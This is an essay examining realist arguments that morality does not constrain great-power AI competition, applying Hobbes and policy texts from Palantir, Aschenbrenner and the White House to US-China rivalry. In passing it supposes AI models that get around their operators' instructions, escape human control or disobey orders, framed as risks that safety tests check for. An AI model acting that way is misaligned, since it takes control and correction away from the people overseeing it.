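# Realist claims that morality does not constrain great-power AI competition

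## What realists claim, and what it would mean for morality to constrain states

Realism is a tradition in the study of international relations that explains world politics mainly by states' competition for security and power. Its usual opponents, liberals and idealists, put more weight on cooperation and shared rules. Many realists also doubt that moral rules have much bearing on how states treat one another, and some deny that they have any. The doubt goes back at least to Thucydides, the Greek historian of the fifth century BCE, and some now apply it to the rivalry between the United States and China over artificial intelligence. They argue that if having the strongest AI could determine which states stay independent, a state has no room for moral scruples about how it gets that AI first.

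Realists disagree about whether and how morality constrains states. "Realism" covers several claims about morality, and a person can accept one and reject the rest.

### The realist picture of the world

Realists see states as the main actors in world politics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* explains. Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist who recast realism in 1979, acknowledged other actors but thought them relatively unimportant. AI fits this premise less well than missiles do because it depends heavily on private companies and global supply chains. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, lists this dependence among the ways AI differs from earlier strategic technologies.

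States live in anarchy, which in this literature means that no government above them can make and enforce rules. Two neighbours can trade peacefully for a century under anarchy, but neither has a police force to call if the other attacks. Most realists infer self-help from anarchy, meaning that each state must see to its own security because nobody else has both the duty and the power to do so. Allies may come to its aid, but they may also decide not to. Some scholars reject the inference. Alexander Wendt, for example, argues that self-help is a practice states have built up among themselves, and that anarchy alone does not produce it.

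A state in this position puts survival first, meaning its continued existence as an independent political unit. A state can lose rank and still survive, as Britain did when it ceased to be the world's leading power in the twentieth century but remained independent. States need power to survive, though realists differ on whether states also want it for its own sake. Classical realists such as Hans Morgenthau and Reinhold Niebuhr traced the struggle for power to human nature and kept a place for moral judgment in politics. Structural realists, most notably Waltz, explain state behaviour by anarchy and the distribution of power, and say less about morality.

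A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to be safer make others less safe and lead them to arm. Suppose a state builds an AI system to find flaws in its own networks so that it can repair them. The same system can find flaws in a neighbour's networks. The neighbour cannot tell which use the builder intends, so it builds one too, and both end up less secure although neither wanted a fight. The dilemma is most severe where defensive and offensive weapons look alike and where attack is easier than defence. With AI, rivals are also likely to disagree about who is ahead, because nobody can count AI as one counts planes or missiles (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

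A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A state whose AI could disable an enemy's nuclear forces before they launched would have one, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists such cyberattacks among the things advanced AI might make possible. The size of the lead matters as much as the power of the system. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that a very advanced AI might give its owner this advantage over a country using today's systems but not over one only slightly behind. Together with the security dilemma, the idea explains much of the urgency in talk of an AI race. A state that falls behind in an ordinary arms race can try to catch up the next year, but a rival's decisive strategic advantage would take that chance away.

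By late 2026 the United States and China were competing over AI while also negotiating about its dangers. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a dialogue on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred word for AI, though researchers use it for AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen later that month, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called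 for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account that the two leaders agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said new American curbs on AI chips had strained the truce between the two countries. It is still unclear how far both sides are racing, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

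### Four claims about states and morality

The simplest realist claim is that states ignore morality. Brian Orend, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war, calls this descriptive realism and distinguishes two versions. In the first, states do not act morally because moral reasons fail to motivate them, and in the second, they cannot act morally because any state that tried would be harmed in competition with other states. Realists of either sort can still explain why governments talk so much about justice. In 1939, E. H. Carr observed that politicians use such language to disguise their own countries' interests.

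Amoral realism is the claim that moral obligations do not bind states in dealing with each other. An amoral realist can accept that states sometimes behave well. A government might send food to a starving neighbour out of kindness, and on this view it would have done more than it owed. The Athenian envoys in Thucydides' Melian Dialogue come close to the position, and Thomas Hobbes later gave an argument for it based on the lack of a common power over states.

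A realist can also grant that states have obligations to each other but hold that necessity overrides them. The natural model is Niccolò Machiavelli, who justified immoral acts in politics but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, never refused to admit that they were evil. On this view, a statesman who breaks a promise to another state out of necessity still does wrong, but has sufficient reason to do it.

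Finally, some realists hold that states have a morality of their own, which statesmen exercise through prudence, by judging possible actions by their likely political consequences. This is the classical realists' position, and both Morgenthau and Max Weber gave versions of it. The nineteenth-century German historian Heinrich von Treitschke also believed that the state had its own morality, but he thought its supreme duty was to increase its own power, and he regarded treaties as binding only while they were expedient. Morgenthau's view allows a statesman to reject an action because of what it would do to others, whereas Treitschke's gives him little reason to consider others except as obstacles to the state's power.

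| Claim | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| States in fact ignore morality | Descriptive | Cases in which a state gave up an advantage for moral reasons |
| No moral obligations hold between states (amoral realism) | Normative | A sound argument that some duty, such as the duty not to massacre foreigners, needs no common government behind it |
| Obligations hold, but necessity overrides them | Normative, with a factual condition | Proof that survival was not at stake, or that a less harmful course would have secured it |
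| States have a morality of their own, exercised through prudence | Normative, and dependent on forecasts | An argument that some acts are wrong whatever follows from them |

Only the first row of the table describes how states behave. The claim that states have no obligations to one another is about what governments owe, so no record of what they have done could confirm it. It can sound like a description because it is worded as a report that something is missing.

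For the same reason, the claim that states ignore morality does not entail that they have no moral obligations. A speed limit still applies when most drivers exceed it. To conclude that states have no obligations, a realist needs another premise, usually that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. This principle helps only the version of descriptive realism in which states cannot act morally, and only if "cannot" is meant literally. A government that would suffer greatly from restraint can still choose it. Michael Walzer, the best-known modern just-war theorist, objects that talk of necessity in foreign policy is exaggerated, since governments usually choose among several courses of action, often after long debate. Real inability would also make realist advice pointless, because a state that can do nothing except compete does not need to be urged to compete.

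Some realists give states advice rather than describing how they behave. Orend calls this prescriptive realism. On this view, a state ought to leave morality out of its foreign policy, because more ruthless states will exploit a scrupulous one, or because moralizing offends societies with other values. This "ought" is based on self-interest, so the state may also have a moral duty that it would neglect by following the advice. A prescriptive realist may still endorse rules against aggression or attacks on civilians, because stable conventions make rivals more predictable and limit the damage of war. Such a realist and a moralist might sign the same AI agreement for different reasons, but the realist would lose the reason to keep it once breaking it became safe and profitable.

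In *The Ethics of Realism*, the political scientist Jack Donnelly (2009) calls sweeping denials that morality constrains states "descriptively inaccurate and prescriptively perverse" and recommends reading realism as a cautionary ethic of prudence. Lavina Lee, in a textbook chapter on ethics in international relations, adds that realism was never purely descriptive, since it contains assumptions about how a state ought to define its national interest. That seems right. A government that defines its interest as keeping its lead in AI has chosen what to value before it applies any theory of anarchy.

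### Limits that bind and limits that work

The claim that morality does not constrain states can mean two things. It can mean that no moral limit has authority over states, so a state that crosses one does nothing wrong. It can also mean that moral limits have no effect, so states act as they would have without them. A limit can fail to stop a state and still have authority over it. When a government gasses a village, hardly anyone concludes that the ban on chemical weapons did not apply. A limit can also change what states do without their regarding it as a duty, as when two enemies spare each other's cities purely from fear of retaliation.

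The agreement announced after the Shenzhen summit shows why both meanings matter. Governments faced the moral question of whether they ought to keep humans involved in military decisions before Trump and Xi met. Whether the agreement will change what either army buys or how it trains is a factual question, which we will be able to answer from procurement records and exercises. A realist who predicts that both armies will ignore the agreement may well be right, but that prediction doesn't answer the moral question.

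Whether morality influences states can still affect what it requires of them. A duty to keep a limit jointly with a rival differs from a duty to keep it alone. A state that disarms while its rival does not may endanger its own citizens and achieve nothing. So evidence that a rival will cheat can change what a state ought to do without showing that it has no obligations. The state might still owe the rival an honest offer, or a serious effort to find out whether each side could verify the other's compliance.

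### One decision under the four claims

Suppose a company working closely with its government has trained a powerful new model. Two sets of tests need eight more weeks. One checks whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon, and the other checks whether it follows its operators' instructions when it could get around them. Intelligence agencies estimate that a rival state is five weeks away from a comparable system. Officials have to decide whether to release the model now.

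The claim that states ignore morality implies that officials deciding whether to release an AI model will release it, whatever they say about responsibility. If they wait, the claim may still be true, because they might be waiting out of fear that a faulty model would damage their own networks. Only evidence about their reasons could settle whether morality constrained them. Predicting that officials will release the model also doesn't help them decide whether they should.

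Amoral realism would free the officials from any obligation to the people abroad whom the release might kill. But it concerns only what states owe each other, so it does not change the government's duties to its own citizens. An engineered disease would not stop at the border, so those duties alone may require the officials to finish the tests. Amoral realism makes the most difference when the danger falls mainly on foreigners, for instance if the plan is to try the untested model first in operations against a third country.

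On the necessity view, the officials also have an obligation to people abroad, which they may set aside only under three conditions. A three-week gap would have to threaten the state's independence, not just its rank or its companies' sales. Early release would have to remove that threat. And there must be no safer way to remove it, such as running the most important tests first or confining the model to defensive work inside the government. Even then the obligation keeps some force, so the officials should use the model as narrowly as they can, keep testing while it runs, and return to normal practice when the emergency ends. But if the state must always be ahead, the emergency never ends, and the necessity view becomes very hard to tell apart from amoral realism in practice.

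Prudence requires officials to consider what is likely to happen next, including what the rival will do. If the rival learns that the officials skipped their tests, it has a reason to skip its own, and within a few months both countries could be relying on systems that neither has properly examined. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly argues that states which cut safety rules to gain an edge give their adversaries new vulnerabilities to exploit. A prudent official could still decide to release the system if the remaining tests are minor and the rival has a record of using every advantage to coerce its neighbours. The decision depends on estimates that the official is responsible for making carefully.

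The answers change again if the decision is whether to start training a more powerful successor before tests on the present model are complete. Nothing has been released yet, so the immediate danger to people abroad is smaller. But the rival cannot see into the laboratory and has to guess how fast the work is going, and a cautious government in its place would probably assume the worst.

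## How the claim is made about AI

One of the most widely read recent arguments for pressing ahead with military AI comes from Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis and AI software to armies and intelligence agencies. In April 2026 it posted a 22-point summary of *The Technological Republic*, a 2025 book by its chief executive, Alexander Karp, and its head of corporate affairs, Nicholas Zamiska. The post drew 32 million views within days (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*). In *The Technological Republic, in brief*, Karp and Zamiska assume that somebody will build AI weapons and ask only who will build them and for what purpose. They write that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about the merits of such technologies.

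Karp (2023) used the line about adversaries before the book appeared, in *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, a New York Times essay against calls to halt work on the most advanced AI. He granted that fears about AI were "not unjustified" and asked for a regulatory framework to limit how AI programs connect themselves to power grids, defence networks and air traffic control. He also disclosed that Palantir had a stake in the debate. In the 2026 summary, he and Zamiska kept the line but left out the proposed limits.

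As a prediction, the sentence belongs with the claim that states ignore morality, although Karp and Zamiska apply it only to America's adversaries. It doesn't imply that Americans should build anything unless we add a premise about what Americans owe. Karp and Zamiska supply one in the first of their 22 points: Silicon Valley owes a "moral debt" to the country that made its rise possible, and its engineers have an "affirmative obligation" to take part in national defence. In *The Technological Republic*, they connect this obligation to individual rights, whose modern protection they credit to the West. They call the debate about building AI weapons theatrical because they think they already know the right answer. But in their seventh point, they accept continued debate about whether military action abroad is appropriate, provided the country equips the people it sends.

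Karp and Zamiska's intended audience helps explain their moral vocabulary. Quiroz-Gutierrez reads their passage on AI weapons as an answer to employees who resist military work. In 2018 Google declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, after staff protested, and Palantir took on the work. An engineer who thinks it wrong to build weapons is unlikely to change her mind on hearing that states are amoral, so Karp and Zamiska have to persuade her that refusing is wrong.

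Karp and Zamiska also want more than a duty of defence would obviously justify. According to RevDem's *America's Discontent with Democracy* (2025), a review of their book, they call for a new Manhattan Project to give the United States and its allies exclusive control of the most advanced AI weapons. The United States has had nuclear-armed rivals since 1949 and has remained independent without a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Karp and Zamiska would answer that supremacy protects more than Americans. In an excerpt published in The Free Press, they credit American military power with helping to prevent a great-power war for nearly a century, and ask whether America will do "what it takes to preserve global peace". Peace is a moral and generous aim, but "what it takes" sets no limit on the means.

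### "The free world must prevail"

The best-known version of the argument from freedom came earlier, in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which has a chapter called "The Free World Must Prevail". He expected AI systems to take over AI research and produce superintelligence soon afterwards, and he thought a lead of a year or two could then give one side an overwhelming military advantage. He argued that America had to get there first because liberal democracy might not survive anywhere if the Chinese Communist Party held that lead. He added that a comfortable lead would let America slow down at the most dangerous stage to work on safety.

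Aschenbrenner called his position "AGI realism". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly all cognitive tasks. By "realism" he meant a middle course between people who expect AI to destroy humanity and people who want to develop it without restraint. The term has little to do with the realism of Morgenthau or Waltz.

Aschenbrenner's argument fits awkwardly with structural realism, which gives every great power the same reason to compete whatever its form of government. His reason is available only to free countries. It depends on a moral comparison between American and Chinese control of superintelligence and a forecast of what a lead would make possible. That puts him nearest to the realists who judge actions by their likely consequences, and he counts consequences for people outside the United States. But the comparison needs more defence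 than he gives it. Someone in Brazil or Kenya may well prefer an American lead to a Chinese one and still object to living under either country's unchecked power.

### What American officials say

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a defence rating that would give AI supplies national priority. All twelve voted for the report, including Jacob Helberg, who was also an adviser to Karp.

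The commissioners wrote of defending "shared interests and values" against China and accused it of disregarding global norms and breaking international law in its treatment of Philippine ships. Someone who thinks states owe each other nothing could still object that China's conduct harms American interests, but not that China failed in an obligation. A year later, the commission put a new agency for economic statecraft at the top of its list of recommendations, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

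By then the Trump administration had made winning the race official policy. In his statement opening the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" in the White House announcement of the plan. On its page about the plan, the White House promises Americans human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security if the United States wins. The plan also includes research on controlling AI systems, tests of advanced models and investment in biosecurity, so even this plan doesn't put speed above everything else.

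The view that necessity overrides obligation requires a threat to survival, and a state can lose dominance without facing one. The plan's introduction, which the think tank CNAS reproduces with its researchers' comments in *Noteworthy* (2025), compares the AI race to the space race. The Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon in 1969 and remained a superpower for another two decades. If the AI race is similar, Washington has good reasons to want to win it but faces no emergency that would excuse a serious wrong.

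Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, appears to think that survival is at stake, though the account of his view is second-hand. In an interview in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, said Bessent fears China would use superintelligence to destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and hold the country in permanent subservience. Sheehan doubts this forecast, but an official who believed it could plead necessity if racing was also the safest way to prevent that outcome.

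The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) is the only official text that discusses realism by name. It describes Trump's foreign policy as "realistic without being 'realist'", but then adopts "Flexible Realism", which means seeking good relations with other countries without pressing them to become democracies. Prescriptive realists give much the same advice. The strategy also ranks the survival of the United States as an independent republic first among its aims, as most realists would.

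The 2025 National Security Strategy makes moral claims that an amoral realist would reject. It calls it "natural and just" for all nations to put their own interests first, and cites the Declaration of Independence for the idea that nations have an equal station under the laws of nature. If all nations have this right, so does China, and Chinese officials who invest heavily in AI to avoid dependence on America would be acting justly by the White House's own standard. The strategy also rejects "global domination" for the United States, four months after the Action Plan announced a race for "global dominance" in AI. The White House could reply that leading an industry is different from ruling the world. That is a fair answer for chips and technical standards, but it fails if the lead amounts to a decisive strategic advantage.

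Trump's remarks on 13 September 2026 are harder to classify. A reporter in Ireland asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation, a day after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for slower development. Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He accepted that some regulation was necessary and said winning would help address the risks, as AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) also reports.

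Later that month, before talks with Xi, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). By 9 November he seemed more open to guardrails (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Ten days later he was again warning against robust regulation (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026).

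Trump does not deny in any of these remarks that morality applies to the race. In September he mostly denied the danger, and someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will see no conflict between speed and responsibility. His critics therefore disagree with him largely about facts. "Whoever wins AI wins" also leaves the prize unstated. It could be independence, or money and prestige, and the moral case for risking other people's lives is very different in each case.

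Some analysts outside government think the official line is too soft. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, complain that the Action Plan mentions China only twice. They expect that China would sign an AI treaty in order to cheat, while American law would make American companies comply. They also consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They think the only plausible way to keep military superiority is to develop AI as quickly as possible.

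Dodge and Hochberg oppose a treaty on prudential grounds, because of what they expect it to do, and much of their objection would disappear if each side could verify the other's compliance. They worry about the United States because they assume it would keep its word and its rival would not. Expecting the United States to comply is hard to reconcile with the claim that states in general ignore their obligations.

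### The view from China

Some people in China also describe the AI race as a contest their country must not lose. In July 2026, Huang Ping, an assistant dean at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, called it a "knockout game" and warned that China could lose its technological sovereignty and national security (Zhou 2026, *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'*). His remedies are mostly domestic. He wants China to back open-source AI against costly American models and to shift basic research from state universities to leading technology companies.

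Huang is an academic writing for a think tank's social media account, so his article is weak evidence of government policy. It is useful mainly because it mirrors Bessent's fear. If losing this race means losing independence, each government can plead necessity against the other, and an American who accepts that excuse from Washington has to accept it from Beijing. Aschenbrenner avoids this result because his argument rests on the difference between free and unfree governments.

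In public, Chinese leaders talk more about cooperation. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Dodge and Hochberg regard the proposal as a way to slow the country in the lead while China catches up. They may be right, but a government that sincerely feared AI might make the same offer, so it is weak evidence of motive.

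It is also unclear whether Beijing thinks it is in a race to superintelligence. When Thompson asked several specialists in September 2026, Sheehan said that AI is by far the technology China's leaders care about most, but that Xi sees it as a way to improve a huge number of industries. The government's main policy, "AI+", combines AI with manufacturing and scientific research. Americans debating AI, by contrast, treat almost every advance as a sign of whether AGI is near.

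Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who calls himself an outlier, thinks Chinese companies are more serious about AGI than most people believe. Two leading laboratories, DeepSeek and Moonshot, say AGI is their goal. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 shows that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building it. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robotics and contact with the physical world, while Americans more often imagine software rapidly improving itself.

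Liang's remarks are better evidence than a company slogan because he made them in private, although founders have a reason to impress investors. They are evidence of one company's ambition. The evidence about the government is weaker, and Sheehan's account suggests that the state is competing hard in AI but hasn't decided that superintelligence is its goal.

Karp and Zamiska's prediction that adversaries "will proceed" was about technology with military uses. Thompson describes people in AI who reason the same way about superintelligence. They start from the belief that America ought to slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but they think it can't unless China does, and that China won't. Proof that China is building AI-guided drones would support Karp and Zamiska's prediction, but it would be weak evidence that China would refuse to slow down on superintelligence.

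### Who makes the amoral claim

None of these speakers says outright that moral obligations do not bind states. Karp and Zamiska come closest in an excerpt from *The Technological Republic* in Semafor, where they praise the "unsentimental disentanglement of the moral from the strategic" by Thomas Schelling, an economist who analysed threats of violence as a form of bargaining. A person can separate moral from strategic questions and still take both seriously, as a surgeon can work out how to amputate a leg before deciding whether to do it.

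The rest of the excerpt makes an amoral reading even less likely. Karp and Zamiska object to people who think that being morally right excuses them from considering relative power. They also criticise the physicist Percy Bridgman's remark that scientists bear no responsibility for the facts they find, and they accuse Silicon Valley of amorality, complaining that young programmers never ask what ought to be built.

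Most of these speakers argue that racing is right. But amoral realism allows for duties to one's own citizens, so Rubio's statement and the Action Plan's promises to the American people are consistent with it. To rule out amoral realism, a speaker has to recognise some obligation abroad. The National Security Strategy recognises such an obligation when it refers to the equal station of nations, as do the commissioners when they appeal to international law. Aschenbrenner's concern for freedom outside America also suggests one.

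A sceptic might reply that this moral language only disguises national interests, as Carr thought politicians' talk of justice did. Officials have reason not to tell allies that foreigners don't count, so their public texts would probably look much the same even if some of them privately believed it. But an argument from duty can be tested whether or not the person making it is sincere. If engineers have a duty to help defend their country, as Karp and Zamiska say, and a faster race would leave that country less safe, then that duty is a reason to slow down.

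## Hobbes and the argument from the lack of a common power

An old philosophical argument seems to imply that states owe each other nothing, though officials and executives rarely say so. It draws on Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who published *Leviathan* in 1651, at the end of the English Civil War. His main subject was why people need a sovereign, a ruler or assembly with the power to settle disputes and punish rule-breakers. He wrote little about relations between states, so his readers have mostly inferred his view from what he wrote about people without a government.

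In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes people living without a common power. They are roughly equal, since the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or with allies. When two of them want something that only one can have, they become enemies. Even a person who is content with what he has must worry about attack, and his safest course is to strike first and master others until nobody left could endanger him. Hobbes calls this "anticipation". He adds that some people enjoy conquest for its own sake, so modest people who only defend themselves will not last long.

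Hobbes uses "war" to mean a condition in which people are known to be ready to fight and nobody has any assurance that they won't. He compares it to bad weather, which can last for days with only a shower or two of rain. He argues that without a common power there is no law, and that without law "nothing can be unjust".

Hobbes doubted that people everywhere had ever lived without a common power at the same time, but he saw one clear example in the kings of his own day. He wrote that they are always "in the state and posture of gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours.

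### The argument applied to AI

A Hobbesian case for unrestrained competition in AI can be set out in five steps:

1. No power stands above states that could make them keep to limits.
2. Without such a power, no state can be assured that others will keep to limits.
3. No one is obliged to keep limits that others will not keep, at the price of its own ruin.
4. An AI lead bears on survival, so a state that holds back while its rivals press on risks ruin.
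5. So no state is obliged to limit its pursuit of an AI lead.

The Hobbesian argument is about what states owe, whereas the structural realist John Mearsheimer claims that anarchy pushes great powers to compete regardless of what they owe. The Hobbesian argument also treats states like persons, an analogy that the cosmopolitan philosopher Charles Beitz later attacked.

The first step only restates what anarchy means. Hobbes defends the second and third in chapter 14 of the same edition, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*. He argues that promises are too weak to restrain ambition and anger unless people also fear punishment, so whoever keeps his side of a bargain first "does but betray himself to his enemy". He also says a person should give up his freedom to do as he likes only when others give up theirs, because otherwise he would make himself prey, "which no man is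 bound to". The fourth step is a claim about technology and military power, which nothing in Hobbes can settle.

The argument has a gap. Its second step is that a state cannot be sure its rivals will keep to a limit, but under the third, the state is excused only if they will not. I may be unsure whether a friend will repay a loan without having any reason to think he won't. Hobbes closes the gap by holding that where there is no common power, an agreement to be carried out later is void "upon any reasonable suspicion". But a state then needs grounds for its suspicion, and good evidence that a rival is complying could remove them.

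The conclusion in step five is also too broad. The premises support only a much weaker claim, that no state is obliged to keep a limit on its own if doing so would put its survival at risk. Most opponents of racing could accept that claim. Many limits on AI don't carry this risk. For example, a country with a year's lead can finish eight weeks of safety tests and still be far ahead.

### An obligation suspended for want of assurance

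Hobbes thought that people without a government still have duties. They can use reason to discover rules for staying alive, which he calls laws of nature. Under the first law, everyone must seek peace as far as there is hope of getting it, and may use every advantage of war only when there is no such hope. He contrasts these laws with the right of nature, which is each person's liberty to do whatever they judge best for their own preservation.

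In chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature* in the Standard Ebooks edition, Hobbes explains how the duties and the liberty fit together. The laws of nature always bind *in foro interno*, in conscience, so a person must always want them to take effect. They bind *in foro externo*, in action, only when he has enough security that others will observe them too. Someone who kept every promise among people who kept none would bring about "his own certain ruin", and rules meant to preserve life cannot require that. But someone who has that security and still refuses to observe them "seeketh not peace, but war".

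For Hobbes, the obligation is suspended while a state lacks assurance that others will comply, and it applies again once the state has that assurance. Suppose the United States would accept a cap on the largest AI training runs if it could check that China was keeping to the same cap. Hobbes would allow it to train above the cap while it has no way to check. If inspectors or some technical method later made checking possible, it would have to keep to the cap, whereas a state with no obligation could continue as before.

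The same rules apply to governments. At the end of chapter 30, Hobbes equates the law of nations with the law of nature and says that it binds the consciences of sovereigns. In *Hobbes and the Foundations of Modern International Thought*, Armitage (2006) points out that Hobbes had already equated the two in *The Elements of Law* in 1640 and gave his fullest explanation in *De Cive* two years later. In chapter 30 he also gives each sovereign the same right to protect his people that a person has to protect his own body. That right is broad, but it is a right to keep people safe, so a government that wants to lead in AI for prestige or market share cannot appeal to it. In chapter 15 Hobbes says that anyone who fights over "things superfluous" is guilty of the war that follows.

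Hobbes also holds that fear cancels an agreement only if it comes from something that happened after the agreement was made, such as a new sign that the other side will not perform. A danger that did not stop someone from promising cannot later excuse him from keeping his word. By this rule, Dodge and Hochberg's prediction that China would cheat could be a reason for the United States not to sign an AI treaty, but if it signed anyway, it could not break the treaty because of that same prediction.

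Fear of a stronger rival doesn't cancel an agreement. In chapter 14 of Leviathan, Hobbes says that a weaker prince who accepts a bad peace out of fear is bound to keep it unless some new and just cause of fear arises. This is hard to reconcile with his statement in chapter 15 that covenants become valid only once there is a civil power to enforce them. The best explanation is probably that in the chapter 14 cases one side has already performed. A prisoner who promises a ransom has already received his life, and a prince who sues for peace has been spared an attack. Hobbes also argues in chapter 15 that it is reasonable to keep a promise after the other side has kept its part. On this reading, if China shut down a large data centre under an agreement with the United States, the United States would have to do what it had promised in return, even with no world government to enforce the agreement.

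### What the duty to seek peace would require

Two AI powers would first have to look for limits that each could check. A state that blames its conduct on a lack of assurance can hardly refuse to look for any, though Hobbes himself says nothing about verification. It could propose a cap on training runs and a way to measure them, or let the rival's experts watch a safety test. The offer must also be sincere, because Hobbes requires an "unfeigned and constant endeavour". He holds that a person can break a law of nature while outwardly obeying it, if his purpose is against it. A government that opened AI talks only to slow its rival down would break the law of nature in this way. The talks on AI that the United States and China began in 2026 may be a start, depending on what the two governments intend by them.

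The terms of an AI treaty would have to be equal. Hobbes says that nobody making peace should demand a right that he would not want everyone else to keep. A treaty that let only America or only China build superintelligence would fail this test. Hobbes's reason is partly practical, since he says that people think themselves equal, even if they are not equal by nature, and will make peace only on equal terms. The country that is behind in AI is likely to see a freeze at present levels as an attempt to keep it behind.

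An AI agreement would also need someone to settle disputes. If American analysts think a Chinese company has trained a forbidden model and the company denies it, the disagreement is about a fact. Hobbes says that nobody is a fit judge in his own cause, and that the parties should submit to an arbitrator who gains nothing from either side's victory. If both sides are equally credible, the arbitrator must rely on third parties. Hobbes adds that mediators must have safe conduct. An AI agreement might need similar protection for inspectors, who would otherwise risk arrest as spies.

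Verification can restore a state's obligation to keep a limit even without enforcement, because the third step of the argument excuses the state only when keeping the limit would cost it its existence. A strict Hobbesian could object that an inspector can report a forbidden training run but has no army to stop it. But if inspectors would notice cheating within a few weeks, and catching up would take only a few weeks more, a state that kept its word would lose some time and survive. Verification would not be enough if a few weeks' head start could be decisive.

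### The fool and the decisive advantage

In chapter 15 Hobbes answers an imaginary opponent he calls "the fool" ("Foole" in the original spelling). The fool thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so pays, especially when the gain would let him ignore "the power of other men". Such a gain is very close to a decisive strategic advantage. Applied to AI, the fool's advice would be to sign a treaty, cheat, and be the first to build a system so powerful that nobody could punish the cheating.

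Hobbes replies that we should judge an action by what the person could reasonably expect from it. A man who stakes his life on a wild gamble has acted foolishly even if he wins. Nobody without a government can survive alone, so everyone needs allies, and allies will not keep a partner who believes in deceiving those who help him. If they do keep him, it is by mistake, and he could not reasonably have counted on that. Hobbes adds that successfully seizing a throne by rebellion teaches others to try the same thing.

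The point about allies would be much weaker against a state that had already won, since a government that could dominate every rival might need no allies. Until it reached that position, though, it would depend on foreign suppliers, on partners who share intelligence, and on its rival not finding out. It would also risk its new system failing or disobeying orders. Hobbes's reply is therefore stronger against planning to cheat than against cheating when victory is nearly certain. It does not apply to two states that race without having agreed to anything, because neither has a promise to break.

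### Amoral and revisionist readings

Realists who take Hobbes as an ally can cite passages that support them. He says that force and fraud are the two chief virtues in war. He leaves each person to judge for himself whether he has reason to be afraid, so a government that wants an excuse for racing can always find one. At the end of chapter 15, he admits that the laws of nature are "improperly" called laws, since they are conclusions about what helps people stay alive. On this reading, Hobbes's instruction to seek peace is advice about a state's own interests, and a state that ignores it wrongs nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly places his view of relations between states near Machiavelli's, though it also describes his approach as "prudential and pacific".

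*The Domestic Analogy Revisited*, Grewal's 2016 essay on Hobbes and international order, cites two other scholars who lend the amoral reading some support. Grewal quotes Noel Malcolm, a leading Hobbes scholar, who says that Hobbes's commonwealths have no legal duties to outsiders until they make some, but who regards the usual realist picture of Hobbes as close to a caricature. Glen Newey goes further and argues that we should still read Hobbes as a realist despite recent historical work.

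The revisionists think international relations scholars have taken a few pages of Hobbes out of context. Williams (1996), in *Hobbes and international relations*, calls Hobbes "badly misunderstood" and argues that his thinking challenges Kenneth Waltz's structural realism, whose supporters often cite Hobbes. In a passage quoted in an E-International Relations article, Williams says that Hobbes wanted to create new political practices, not to describe how existing states behave. Williams (2005) extends the case to Rousseau and Morgenthau, and argues that all three call for restraint in the use of power and put ethics at the centre of politics.

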